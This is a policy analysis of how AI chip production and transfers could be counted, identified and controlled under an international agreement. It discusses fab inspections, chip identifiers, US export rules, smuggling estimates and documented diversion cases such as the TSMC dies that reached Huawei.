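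If China joins, its plants will need the same inspection as TSMC's. Inspectors could use the same methods as in Taiwan to count dies at SMIC and the plants linked to Huawei, memory stacks at CXMT and any other HBM maker, and finished accelerators at the companies that package them. Low yields would make this harder, because when six dies in ten are faulty, a plant has many more rejects to account for and could pass off good dies as bad ones.

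The draft treaty behind If Anyone Builds It would let members trade chips and chipmaking equipment with each other but not with outsiders, which gives states a reason to join. This incentive is strong for countries that depend on imports, but it weakens for China as SMIC expands production, so access to TSMC's chips is worth more to China now than it will be in a few years. Beijing has already restricted its companies' purchases of foreign chips, even when American licences allowed them.

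### Halting production

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to halt production at plants that inspectors cannot track, because there are so few plants. This fallback makes their argument depend less on perfect counting. If a packaging plant's records don't add up and nobody can explain the gap, the host government can close the line until someone does. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a broader version, a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring and smuggling prevention both fail. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that they had shut down or were making only other kinds of chips.

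The cost of halting AI chip production depends on which step stops. TSMC's sales of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers came to about $64 billion in 2025, according to quarterly figures that Epoch AI collected. Closing those lines would stop the supply of advanced processors for phones and computers, although only an eighth of the wafers were for AI. Closing the CoWoS packaging lines would affect almost only AI chips. The cheaper option is therefore to stop packaging and let the fabs keep running under inspection, with a ban on making accelerator dies. If inspectors cannot enter a fab at all, the whole plant has to close.

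Even a halt that affected only AI chips would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers' chips contained about $52 billion worth of components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. The loss from a halt would be larger, because buyers pay several times as much for the finished accelerators and expect to earn even more from using them. Society would also lose the medical, scientific and commercial work that those chips could have done within the rules. For this reason, If Anyone Builds It favors letting production continue under monitoring.

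A halt also takes time to work. Logic dies leave the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging begins about eight weeks before. If only the fabs stop, packaging plants can keep working for weeks on the dies they already have. Companies also keep finished chips in stock. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell to China. Inspectors would need to count and seal such stocks on the day the halt began.

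Closing a fab requires, above all, an order from a government with authority over it. Taiwan could close a TSMC plant, and China could close one of SMIC's, but the members of an agreement can't close a fab in a country that hasn't joined. They can refuse to sell that country machines and spare parts, which requires them to know where the machines are.

### Tracking the machines that make chips

Chips are useful for a few years, while a fab can produce new ones for much longer. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore recommends stricter rules for equipment than for chips. It warns that a state could join the treaty, use its membership to build up a chip industry, and then withdraw. Koopmanschap and Barten would refuse transfers of chipmaking equipment outside the regime by default. They also suggest tracking the equipment, mainly in case lower thresholds make small secret fabs worthwhile.

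Lithography machines are much easier to count than chips. ASML sold 327 of all types in 2025, whereas accelerators number in the millions. A register could list each machine's serial number, owner and location. ASML would report every delivery, and the fab would confirm it. Inspectors could check ASML's figures with the German company Zeiss, the only supplier of its optics, as a commentary on longform.social points out. The register would also have to include second-hand machines, both those ASML sells (17 in the first half of 2026) and those that owners sell to each other.

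Such a register could be nearly complete for EUV machines from the start, since ASML made all those in commercial use and has sold none to China. DUV machines are harder to monitor. Chinese fabs have at least 340, by one estimate in the Hindustan Times, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. These machines also make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics, and China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. An inspector can't tell from a DUV machine's location whether it is making AI chips, so a register can support inspections of the fab but cannot replace them.

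China is also buying more tools from its own suppliers. Their share of the Chinese market grew from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. A register based on the sales records of ASML and other foreign toolmakers will therefore cover less and less of the equipment Chinese fabs use, unless China reports its own toolmakers' sales.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would further restrict this equipment by pressing allies to match American limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China. Allies that refused would face American controls on foreign machines containing US technology. Their deadline is 150 days according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), but eight months according to a December report in the Hindustan Times. The original bill would also have stopped ASML from servicing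 machines it had already sold to China. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported that congressional leaders had softened this to a licence requirement and agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed it.

Supporters of the bill think China's AI chip production is easiest to control through DUV machines, because SMIC has no other way to make Huawei's processors. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the cost to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Opponents also expect the restrictions to speed up China's development of its own tools. If ASML's technicians had to leave, a Chinese competitor could hire the company's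 local staff and take the machines apart to copy them.

The MATCH Act is meant to deny China equipment, whereas an agreement that included China would need to track that equipment. Servicing is useful for both purposes. A government can withhold spare parts from a fab that refuses inspection, and an engineer repairing a machine can confirm that it is still where the register lists it. A complete ban on servicing would use this leverage once, then lose both the leverage and the engineers' checks. Licensing servicing would preserve both, provided the licences required ASML to report what its engineers found.

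## Counting and identifying chips during fabrication, testing and packaging

Inspectors with access to a fab or packaging plant have two jobs. They check that the number of units entering each stage equals the total that leave it, are destroyed or remain in stock. They also make sure that every good chip has its own identifier, so that each later holder can record the chip's movements. Chipmakers already do much of this work to trace faults back to a batch or a machine. The volumes are small by the industry's standards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

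Nobody has yet run the full procedure with outside inspectors. Shavit outlines the chain of custody, and factories already do most of the individual steps routinely.

### From the order to the tested die

The fab first registers its production lines and every order for a covered chip, listing the designer, the product, the number of wafers and the set of masks. Masks are the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to project a circuit onto the wafer. Every product has its own set, so inspectors can use the register to identify which wafers should carry accelerators. They can often confirm this by eye, because a finished wafer holds about 60 H100 dies, at 814 square millimetres each, but several hundred phone processors, at roughly 100 square millimetres each. If a designer splits an accelerator into many small dies, inspectors have to compare the circuit pattern with the registered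 design instead.

The next step is to count the wafers. Each has a laser-engraved code in a format set by the industry association SEMI, and the fab's software logs that code as the wafer moves from machine to machine. The number of wafers started should equal the number finished, scrapped and still on the line combined. Inspectors can compare the total with deliveries of blank wafers and with the logs of the lithography machines, since each product needs a known number of exposures. Shavit also mentions continuous video monitoring of key machines, an idea borrowed from the oversight of nuclear fuel production. He thinks it may be relatively straightforward to determine the world's output of cutting-edge AI chips this way.

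During wafer testing, the tester produces a map of every die's position and result. SEMI's E142 standard gives these maps a common format, which can also record where a die goes later, such as its place in a tray or on a package. The map is more useful to inspectors than a total count alone, because to misstate the count by several thousand dies, a plant would have to falsify several thousand entries, each with its own position and measurements.

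Inspectors also need a clear definition of a good die. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia's main version uses only 132, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still become an H100. Manufacturers sell weaker dies as cheaper products, so a plant could report excellent dies as fit only for a product that nobody tracks. To prevent this, the register has to include every working die of a covered design, whatever its grade.

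The tester then writes an identifier into each good die by permanently altering tiny fuses in the silicon. This electronic chip ID usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's row and column. Many manufacturers already write one, and the IEEE 1149.1 test standard has included a common command for reading it since 2013. Under a tracking regime, inspectors would copy this ID into the register before the wafer left the test floor. If an accelerator without an entry turned up later, they would know that someone had made it or removed it in secret.

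### Destroying rejects and closing the count

Fabs normally scrap rejected dies or sell them to recyclers. Inspectors would want tighter control, because some rejects partly work and others may be good dies that the plant has wrongly declared bad. They would lock up the rejects, retest a random sample, count the rest and watch the plant shred them. Designers need some failed dies to find out what went wrong, so the register would list those individually until the designers returned them. Shavit proposes an investigation if an owner loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition, and the same rule would suit factories.

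The good dies travel to the packaging plant in sealed boxes, and the plant counts them on arrival. When the plant joins dies and memory, it creates a record that links the identifiers of all the parts to a new package number. For an Nvidia B200, the record lists two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so 1,000 finished B200s should account for 2,000 dies. Without this record, dies could disappear during packaging. The package covers any mark on the die, but a tester can still read the fused identifier through the electrical contacts.

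The final test repeats the count. The tester powers up each accelerator, reads the identifiers and compares them with the packaging record. The plant then destroys the failed units, or takes them apart under supervision if some of the memory is worth saving. Every die that arrived should now be in a working accelerator, in a failed one, in stock or on the list of destroyed parts. Only accelerators that pass receive the register status that allows shipment to the server maker.

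### Four ways to identify a chip

Someone hiding a chip could try to give it the identity of a declared one. The difficulty depends on the kind of identifier.

| Identifier | What it proves | Can someone copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Which label is on the package | Yes, easily |
| Fused identifier | Which number the die reports | The number is not secret, so another device could report it, but changing it on the original die is very hard |
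| Secret key | That the device answering a test has the key | Only by extracting the key or obtaining a copy from the factory |
| Physical fingerprint | That this chip is the one measured at the factory | Very difficult with a good method, but methods vary in quality |

A printed number is enough for counting boxes, because a worker can scan hundreds in an hour without switching anything on. A number fused into the die is better for permanent records, because it stays there through packaging and resale.

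A secret key gives stronger evidence. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to calculate a reply, and the inspector checks the reply against a certificate from the manufacturer. The key never leaves the chip. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, so that cloud customers can check that they are using genuine hardware. Shavit's priorities include resistance to key theft, a burned-in identifier that nobody can alter, and a guarantee that the chip runs only approved firmware. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could also fake the chip's location. O'Gara and colleagues think robust protection against tampering is essential, because attackers may include governments.

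A government that controls the factory may not need to extract keys from the chips, because it could keep copies when the factory installs the keys, or order a hidden weakness in the design. Shavit suggests that chip designers use open-source security components, which rival governments could examine. His examples are Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use, and Google's OpenTitan. Inspectors would still have to examine a sample of finished chips, because the factory might not follow the published design.

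Inspectors could identify a chip by its physical fingerprint, which does not require a stored secret. Transistors on two chips of the same model differ slightly in speed because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and researchers have used such differences to tell nominally identical graphics processors apart. Inspectors would take a reference measurement at the factory and repeat it years later in the data centre. The method has to tolerate temperature changes and ageing, and it must rarely confuse two chips. If it wrongly matched one pair in a million, comparing an unknown chip with the world's 20 million frontier AI chips would produce about 20 false matches, but an inspector who only wanted to confirm that a chip was the one its owner declared would almost never be misled. Fingerprints are therefore more useful for checking a claimed identity than for searching the register.

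A sensible combination is to scan printed codes on every box, store fused identifiers in every record, and use keys or fingerprints on random samples. None of these methods helps if a plant never registers a chip, an omission that inspectors can discover only by counting.

### How a small lie about yield would show

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with 60 die sites each, or 600,000 in all. The true yield is 70 per cent, but the fab declares 69 per cent. Each good die goes into an accelerator with six HBM stacks, as in Nvidia's H200, and for simplicity nothing breaks during packaging.

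| | Declared | True | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die sites | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Good dies | 414,000 | 420,000 | 6,000 |
| Rejects | 186,000 | 180,000 | −6,000 |
| HBM stacks needed | 2,484,000 | 2,520,000 | 36,000 |

The 6,000 hidden dies would weigh about 9 kilograms, so one person could carry them out. If they were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days or one of 10²⁵ FLOP in seven weeks. The four big American designers used roughly 400,000 wafers in 2025. With 60 die sites per wafer, the same lie about all of them would hide 240,000 dies, three times the number needed to exceed even a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

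The yield figure alone would not expose a false declaration by the fab. If every die failed independently, chance would shift the total by only a few hundred dies, and a gap of 6,000 would stand out. In practice, defects cluster and yields can change by several percentage points as engineers adjust the process, so a declared yield of 69 per cent would look normal.

The test records and the rejects are better evidence. If the fab has removed the 6,000 hidden dies, the scrap store will hold 180,000 rejects instead of the declared 186,000. If the hidden dies are still in the store, they make up 3.2 per cent of the declared rejects, and a random sample of 140 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Finding one working die among the rejects would prove little, because testers sometimes fail a good die by mistake. Inspectors would need larger samples and a record of how often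 such mistakes normally happen.

Inspectors could also retest whole wafers before the fab cuts them, choosing the wafers only after the fab has submitted its maps. If the false results were spread evenly, ten wafers would contain about six false results. The fab could make this check less effective by writing off every good die on about 143 wafers instead. Inspectors would then need to retest about 320 wafers at random to have a 99 per cent chance of picking one of the 143. But 143 wafers without a single good die would stand out in the records even without a retest.

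Inspectors could also detect the lie from the memory makers' delivery records. To turn the hidden dies into accelerators, the packaging plant needs 36,000 more stacks than its declared output accounts for. It could claim that these stacks broke, a loss of 1.4 per cent of all stacks delivered, but inspectors could then ask to see them. It could not attribute the loss to failed accelerators, because each failed accelerator also uses up a die, and the declared dies account for only 2,484,000 stacks.

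The number of memory stacks per die depends on the product. An accelerator like the B200 has two dies and eight stacks, so 6,000 hidden dies would make 3,000 accelerators and leave 24,000 stacks unaccounted for. Inspectors need separate figures for each model, because a plant that packages several models could otherwise hide extra stacks by overstating its output of a model that uses more memory.

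The memory check fails if the cheat has a secret stock of HBM or sends the bare dies to an undeclared packaging plant. The count of rejects would still reveal the gap, unless the fab replaced the missing dies with faulty ones from elsewhere. The fab would need 6,000 faulty dies of the right design from wafers missing from its records, so it would also have to hide those wafers, the exposures that made them and the deliveries of blank silicon. A government that controlled the fab, the packaging plant and a memory maker could perhaps do this, but many people would have to take part.

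### The dies that reached Huawei

In the largest known failure at this stage of the supply chain, a die made by TSMC ended up in a product from Huawei, which US export controls barred TSMC from supplying without a licence. The failure did not involve a false count. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for analysis, found the die in 2024 when it opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. According to Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips* (2024), TSMC informed the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Reuters could not determine how the die had got there.

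*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the think tank CSIS, cites reports that Huawei used shell companies to deceive TSMC. US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910 dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis puts the number at more than 2.9 million.

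Even the lower figure is more than 300 times the 6,000 dies hidden in the yield example. At 42 good dies per wafer, that many dies would come from about 48,000 wafers. If each die had a fifth of an H100's performance, together the dies would equal 400,000 H100s, five times the number needed to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

The dies were useful to Huawei for a long time. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC. Most of the 2025 units were 910Cs, which contain two dies each, so the shipments for both years required about 2 million dies. A stock of 2.9 million would have covered all of them. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights again found TSMC dies in October 2025, this time in several samples of the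 910C. TechInsights also found an older type of HBM and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in those samples.

Even if TSMC had accounted for every wafer, destroyed every reject and delivered exactly the number of dies ordered, that would not have prevented any of this, because the false information concerned the customer. Counting shows whether chips have gone missing from a plant, but not whether the company that ordered them will be the one using them.

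Three other checks might have helped. TSMC found the link to Sophgo by comparing designs. A fab holds the masks for every product it makes, so it can make such comparisons before production if it knows what to look for. An inspector could also have asked what product a little-known designer planned to make with 2 million large dies, and who would buy it. The most reliable check would have been to send the dies only to a monitored packaging plant and then follow them to the data centre. Inspectors would then have found the dies missing from the register long before anyone opened a Huawei accelerator.

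The immediate American response was much blunter. The Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024, Reuters reported. The order affected many companies with no known link to Huawei, but it gave officials time to find out whether other customers were doing the same.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

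Two months later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a general rule for foundries, the fabs that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains why foundries could no longer rely on a customer's word alone. Under earlier guidance, a foundry was supposed to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But some chips with fewer transistors exceed the performance limits, and a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Contracts might forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge from those files anyway.

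The rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised". The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company.
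- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a government list of 24 packages the chip and makes the same statement.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a leading phone processor about 20 billion, so the limit clearly separates the two. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The bureau chose these criteria because companies can verify them. A foundry knows which process it used and can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the process's transistor density. Whoever packages the chip knows how many dies are inside and whether they sit next to HBM.

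Until April 2026, designers could become authorised if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent company in an embargoed country and agreed to provide information about themselves. The foundry had to check them for signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a buyer who seemed to be overpaying. It also had to report to the bureau every quarter which products it had sold them and how many. After 13 April 2026, a designer also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status ended 180 days after the application. A new front company in a partner country could therefore exploit this route for about six months before it needed the government's approval.

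Doubts about enforcement weakened the foundry rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, to which the foundry rule referred. This created uncertainty about whether the foundry rule still applied, as Alper reported for Reuters in August 2026. According to a letter of 17 July 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the resulting loophole was still open, and reporting indicated that high-end chips might be reaching Beijing through it. In August the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force.

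### The amendment of November 2026

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 settled the question and made the test stricter. It removes the second and third ways of clearing a chip for many designers, so a statement from the foundry or packaging company about the finished chip is no longer enough. According to the National Law Review (2026), the change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent company is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or in one of several groups of countries that the United States considers risky, including China. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence for any controlled data-centre chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chip is going.

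TSMC could previously check the computing power of some Chinese designs itself and clear those below the limits. Some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to its 7-nanometre process, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC has now told its staff to stop affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence. Chinese designers can generally use only the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also looking more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

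Independent packaging companies were another way around the controls, because they could confirm that a Chinese design was below the limits without any government seeing it. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the rule closes this route. The bureau had some grounds for no longer accepting these companies' statements, since a packaging company that depends on a customer has a reason not to check that customer's chips carefully. But the amendment also excludes honest statements, including those from TSMC, which has packaged many of these chips itself and can count what is inside them.

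The restrictions affect many chips unrelated to AI. TSMC and Samsung also suspended deliveries of smartphone processors to Chinese customers, although an industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license them. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot become authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. TSMC also held some shipments to designers outside China while it checked their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

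This drawback may be acceptable for the US government's purposes. Sophgo was based in China, so under the new rule TSMC would have needed a US licence to supply it with such dies. A shell company outside China with concealed owners would be harder to catch, because enforcing the rule requires knowing who the ultimate parent is.

An agreement between the United States and China could not use nationality as a test, because chips designed in either country would be legal and both governments would want to count them. The technical criteria, such as transistor count and the presence of HBM, would still be useful because they apply equally well to American and Chinese designs.

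Under the 2025 rule, foundries' quarterly reports have to give the designer, the product and the quantity sold, but not the identity of each die. A small but useful change would be to add the dies' fused identifiers. Officials who found an unexplained accelerator could then trace its dies to a particular order and customer. After TechInsights' discovery, investigators could have identified the buyer this way, without searching for a matching design.

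## Controlling transfers from the server maker to the buyer

The identifier in a die helps inspectors only if someone records it every time the chip changes hands. Only a few large companies hold the chips until packaging, but many more buy, assemble, finance, resell and rent the hardware afterward. The large known diversions of AI chips happened after packaging, except for the TSMC dies that reached Huawei.

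### Who holds a chip after packaging

After board makers and server makers such as Supermicro or Dell build the chips into servers, the servers may pass through distributors and resellers before reaching the final customer. That customer could be a cloud company, which rents out computing power, or a lessor, which owns servers and lets someone else operate them. The owner, operator and user can therefore be three companies in three countries. If someone buys the lessor, all its chips come under new control without moving.

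Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this chain to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China, which he had long denied, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Nvidia requires its direct customers, the computer makers, to obey the export rules but sees very little of what happens after that, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Huang's written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), concluded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

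Nvidia has an interest in saying that chips are diverted far down the supply chain, but the largest cases only partly fit that description. Two of them account for about 90% of the computing power in the allegations collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In one, prosecutors accuse people who worked for or with Supermicro. In the other, the cloud company Megaspeed reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. A regulator who followed only the first two sales would have found both buyers. Huang's account fits the many small resellers better.

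### A controlled handover

Inspectors could treat each sale as they treat each stage in a factory, by matching what leaves with what arrives. For an order of 100 servers with eight H100s each, a controlled handover could work like this:

1. The seller applies for a licence that names the buyer, the data centre, the product and the quantity. Until the regulator grants it, the 800 chips stay under the seller's name in the register.
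2. The regulator finds out who ultimately owns and controls the buyer. It also checks that the data centre exists and can use the order. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate for H100s, 800 of them need about 1 megawatt of power.
3. The server maker switches on every server, reads the identifiers of all 800 chips and enters them in the shipping record, together with the numbers of the servers and crates.
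4. The server maker closes each crate with a numbered seal that breaks on opening. The licence names the carrier and the route, and every carrier that takes over the crates checks the seals and signs for them.
5. At the data centre, the buyer checks the seals in front of an inspector, installs the servers and reads the identifiers again. The seller is responsible for any missing chip until the two lists match.
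6. If the matching list does not arrive by a deadline, such as two weeks after the planned delivery, the register alerts the regulator. The regulator then stops further deliveries to that buyer and sends inspectors to the last place where someone confirmed the shipment.

A resale, a change of lessor or a move to another data centre would start the procedure again. Repairs need the same procedure, because a technician could otherwise send a working chip out of the building by claiming it was broken.

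The confirmation has to come from the chips, because labels and boxes are easy to fake. Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House committee cites an investigation by the news site The Information, which reported that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. They stuck the copies on other machines, so an inspector who read only the labels would have concluded that every server was present.

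The deadline conflicts with how data centres work. Huang told the senators that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before being set up. A regime could make buyers unpack early, which would be costly if the building isn't ready, or it could let them keep the boxes sealed and treat the chips as still in transit. Inspectors could then count the seals and open a few boxes at random. The register would also show which buyers regularly order more than they install.

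A lighter version would use notices instead of licences. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that sellers and owners notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. The government could introduce this under its existing powers. The notices would help investigators trace chips, but the chips could be gone by the time anyone read the notice.

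### Refusal or approval by default

A transfer rule needs a default for when the regulator knows too little to decide. If the default is refusal, the seller keeps the chips until the buyer has produced enough evidence. If the default is approval, the seller can ship the chips unless the regulator first finds a reason to stop the transfer.

American rules have used both defaults. Since 2022 the government has required a licence to export the highest-performance chips to China and has refused it by default, with some exceptions, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group that works with public records. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The text in the Federal Register attaches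 conditions. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The final recipient must also screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Exports to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were in practice approved by default until November 2026, and smugglers used these countries as stopovers. Refusing exports to one country therefore does little if the same chips can go to its neighbours without a licence. Sales within the United States are another gap, since an American front company needs no export licence until the goods leave the country.

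The default refusal that Koopmanschap and Barten propose therefore has to cover domestic sales too. The burden falls mainly on honest buyers, who have to wait while officials check them. A regulator can reduce the waiting by approving large operators in advance, so that each later shipment needs only the handover procedure. New companies with unknown owners would still have to wait, which is reasonable because most front companies fit that description.

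### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order large volumes from server makers or chip companies and send part of them on to China. CNAS assumed ranges for the number of such companies and the size of their orders, ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges and recorded the spread of results.

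CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI extended the estimate to 2025 and added a second method, based on allegations of diversion in indictments and news reports. These allegations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this total because courts have not yet judged most of the cases and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of all diversion, with 25 per cent as the central guess. This gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, much as CNAS had done, which gave a central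 estimate of 700,000.

The next table compares the number of chips in the three public estimates. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, built its forecast for 2025 on the CNAS figure for 2024. Each range in brackets has a 90 per cent chance of including the true number, according to the model that produced it.

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
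| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

Epoch AI's combined total has the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer, faster models. That is roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. It is eight times the number of chips needed to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

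These estimates agree with each other partly because they share assumptions. Epoch AI took its range for the number of Chinese sellers in 2024 from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's total. Epoch AI assumed the detection rate of 25 per cent rather than measuring it. It chose the figure by reference to tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators find about a quarter and a third of offences respectively. The safest conclusion is that smugglers moved at least tens of thousands of chips a year and probably hundreds of thousands.

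Trade statistics give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since a smuggler has to hide the goods from Malaysian customs but can declare them in China, where selling them is legal. But countries' trade figures often disagree for harmless reasons, such as different rules for recording where goods came from.

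The estimates stop at the end of 2025, but smuggling continued after that. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth $13 million that the sender had declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). One seizure does not show whether smuggling was growing, and Epoch AI sees reasons for a decline, including looser export rules and the disruption of several large operations.

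### Where the known transfers failed

Public records mostly reveal small deals. C4ADS (2026) searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, and the biggest criminal case involves almost 200 times that amount. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, usually as part of much larger contracts.

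| Case | Hardware involved | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida front company, charged November 2025 | 400 A100s shipped; two later attempts stopped | Check on the buyer | Federal investigation |
| Supermicro servers, charged March 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion bought, most of them allegedly diverted | Transport and inspection at the destination | Government hold on shipments, then an indictment |
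| Invented buyers in Thailand, charged March 2026 | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both unsuccessful | Nothing in the main order, which a company's checks stopped | Compliance checks, then messages in court records |
| Megaspeed, under investigation | About 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find | Confirmation of receipt | Nvidia's site visits and news reports |

In the Florida case, prosecutors say two of the four accused men used a fake property company in Tampa as a front and sent the chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The Justice Department (2025) announced the arrests in November 2025 and described falsified paperwork and fake contracts. Investigators also stopped ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). A licensing officer could have prevented the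 sale by asking why a property company needed 400 data-centre accelerators and where it would install them.

The Supermicro case is much larger and would have been harder to prevent. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants, including Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, which went first to Supermicro's plants in Taiwan. Others then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The trade publication Converge Digest reported that the defendants allegedly used staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff and US officials. Servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China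 within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The controlled handover could have exposed this scheme at several points. According to the indictment, the buyer had no room to store or use so many servers, which a check of its building and power supply should have revealed. Repacking the servers would have broken the seals. Dummy servers with copied labels can fool a visitor, but they could not have returned the identifiers of the missing chips. The main danger would have been the accused insiders, who might have entered false records at the start, so an outsider should read at least a sample of the identifiers before the servers leave the server maker.

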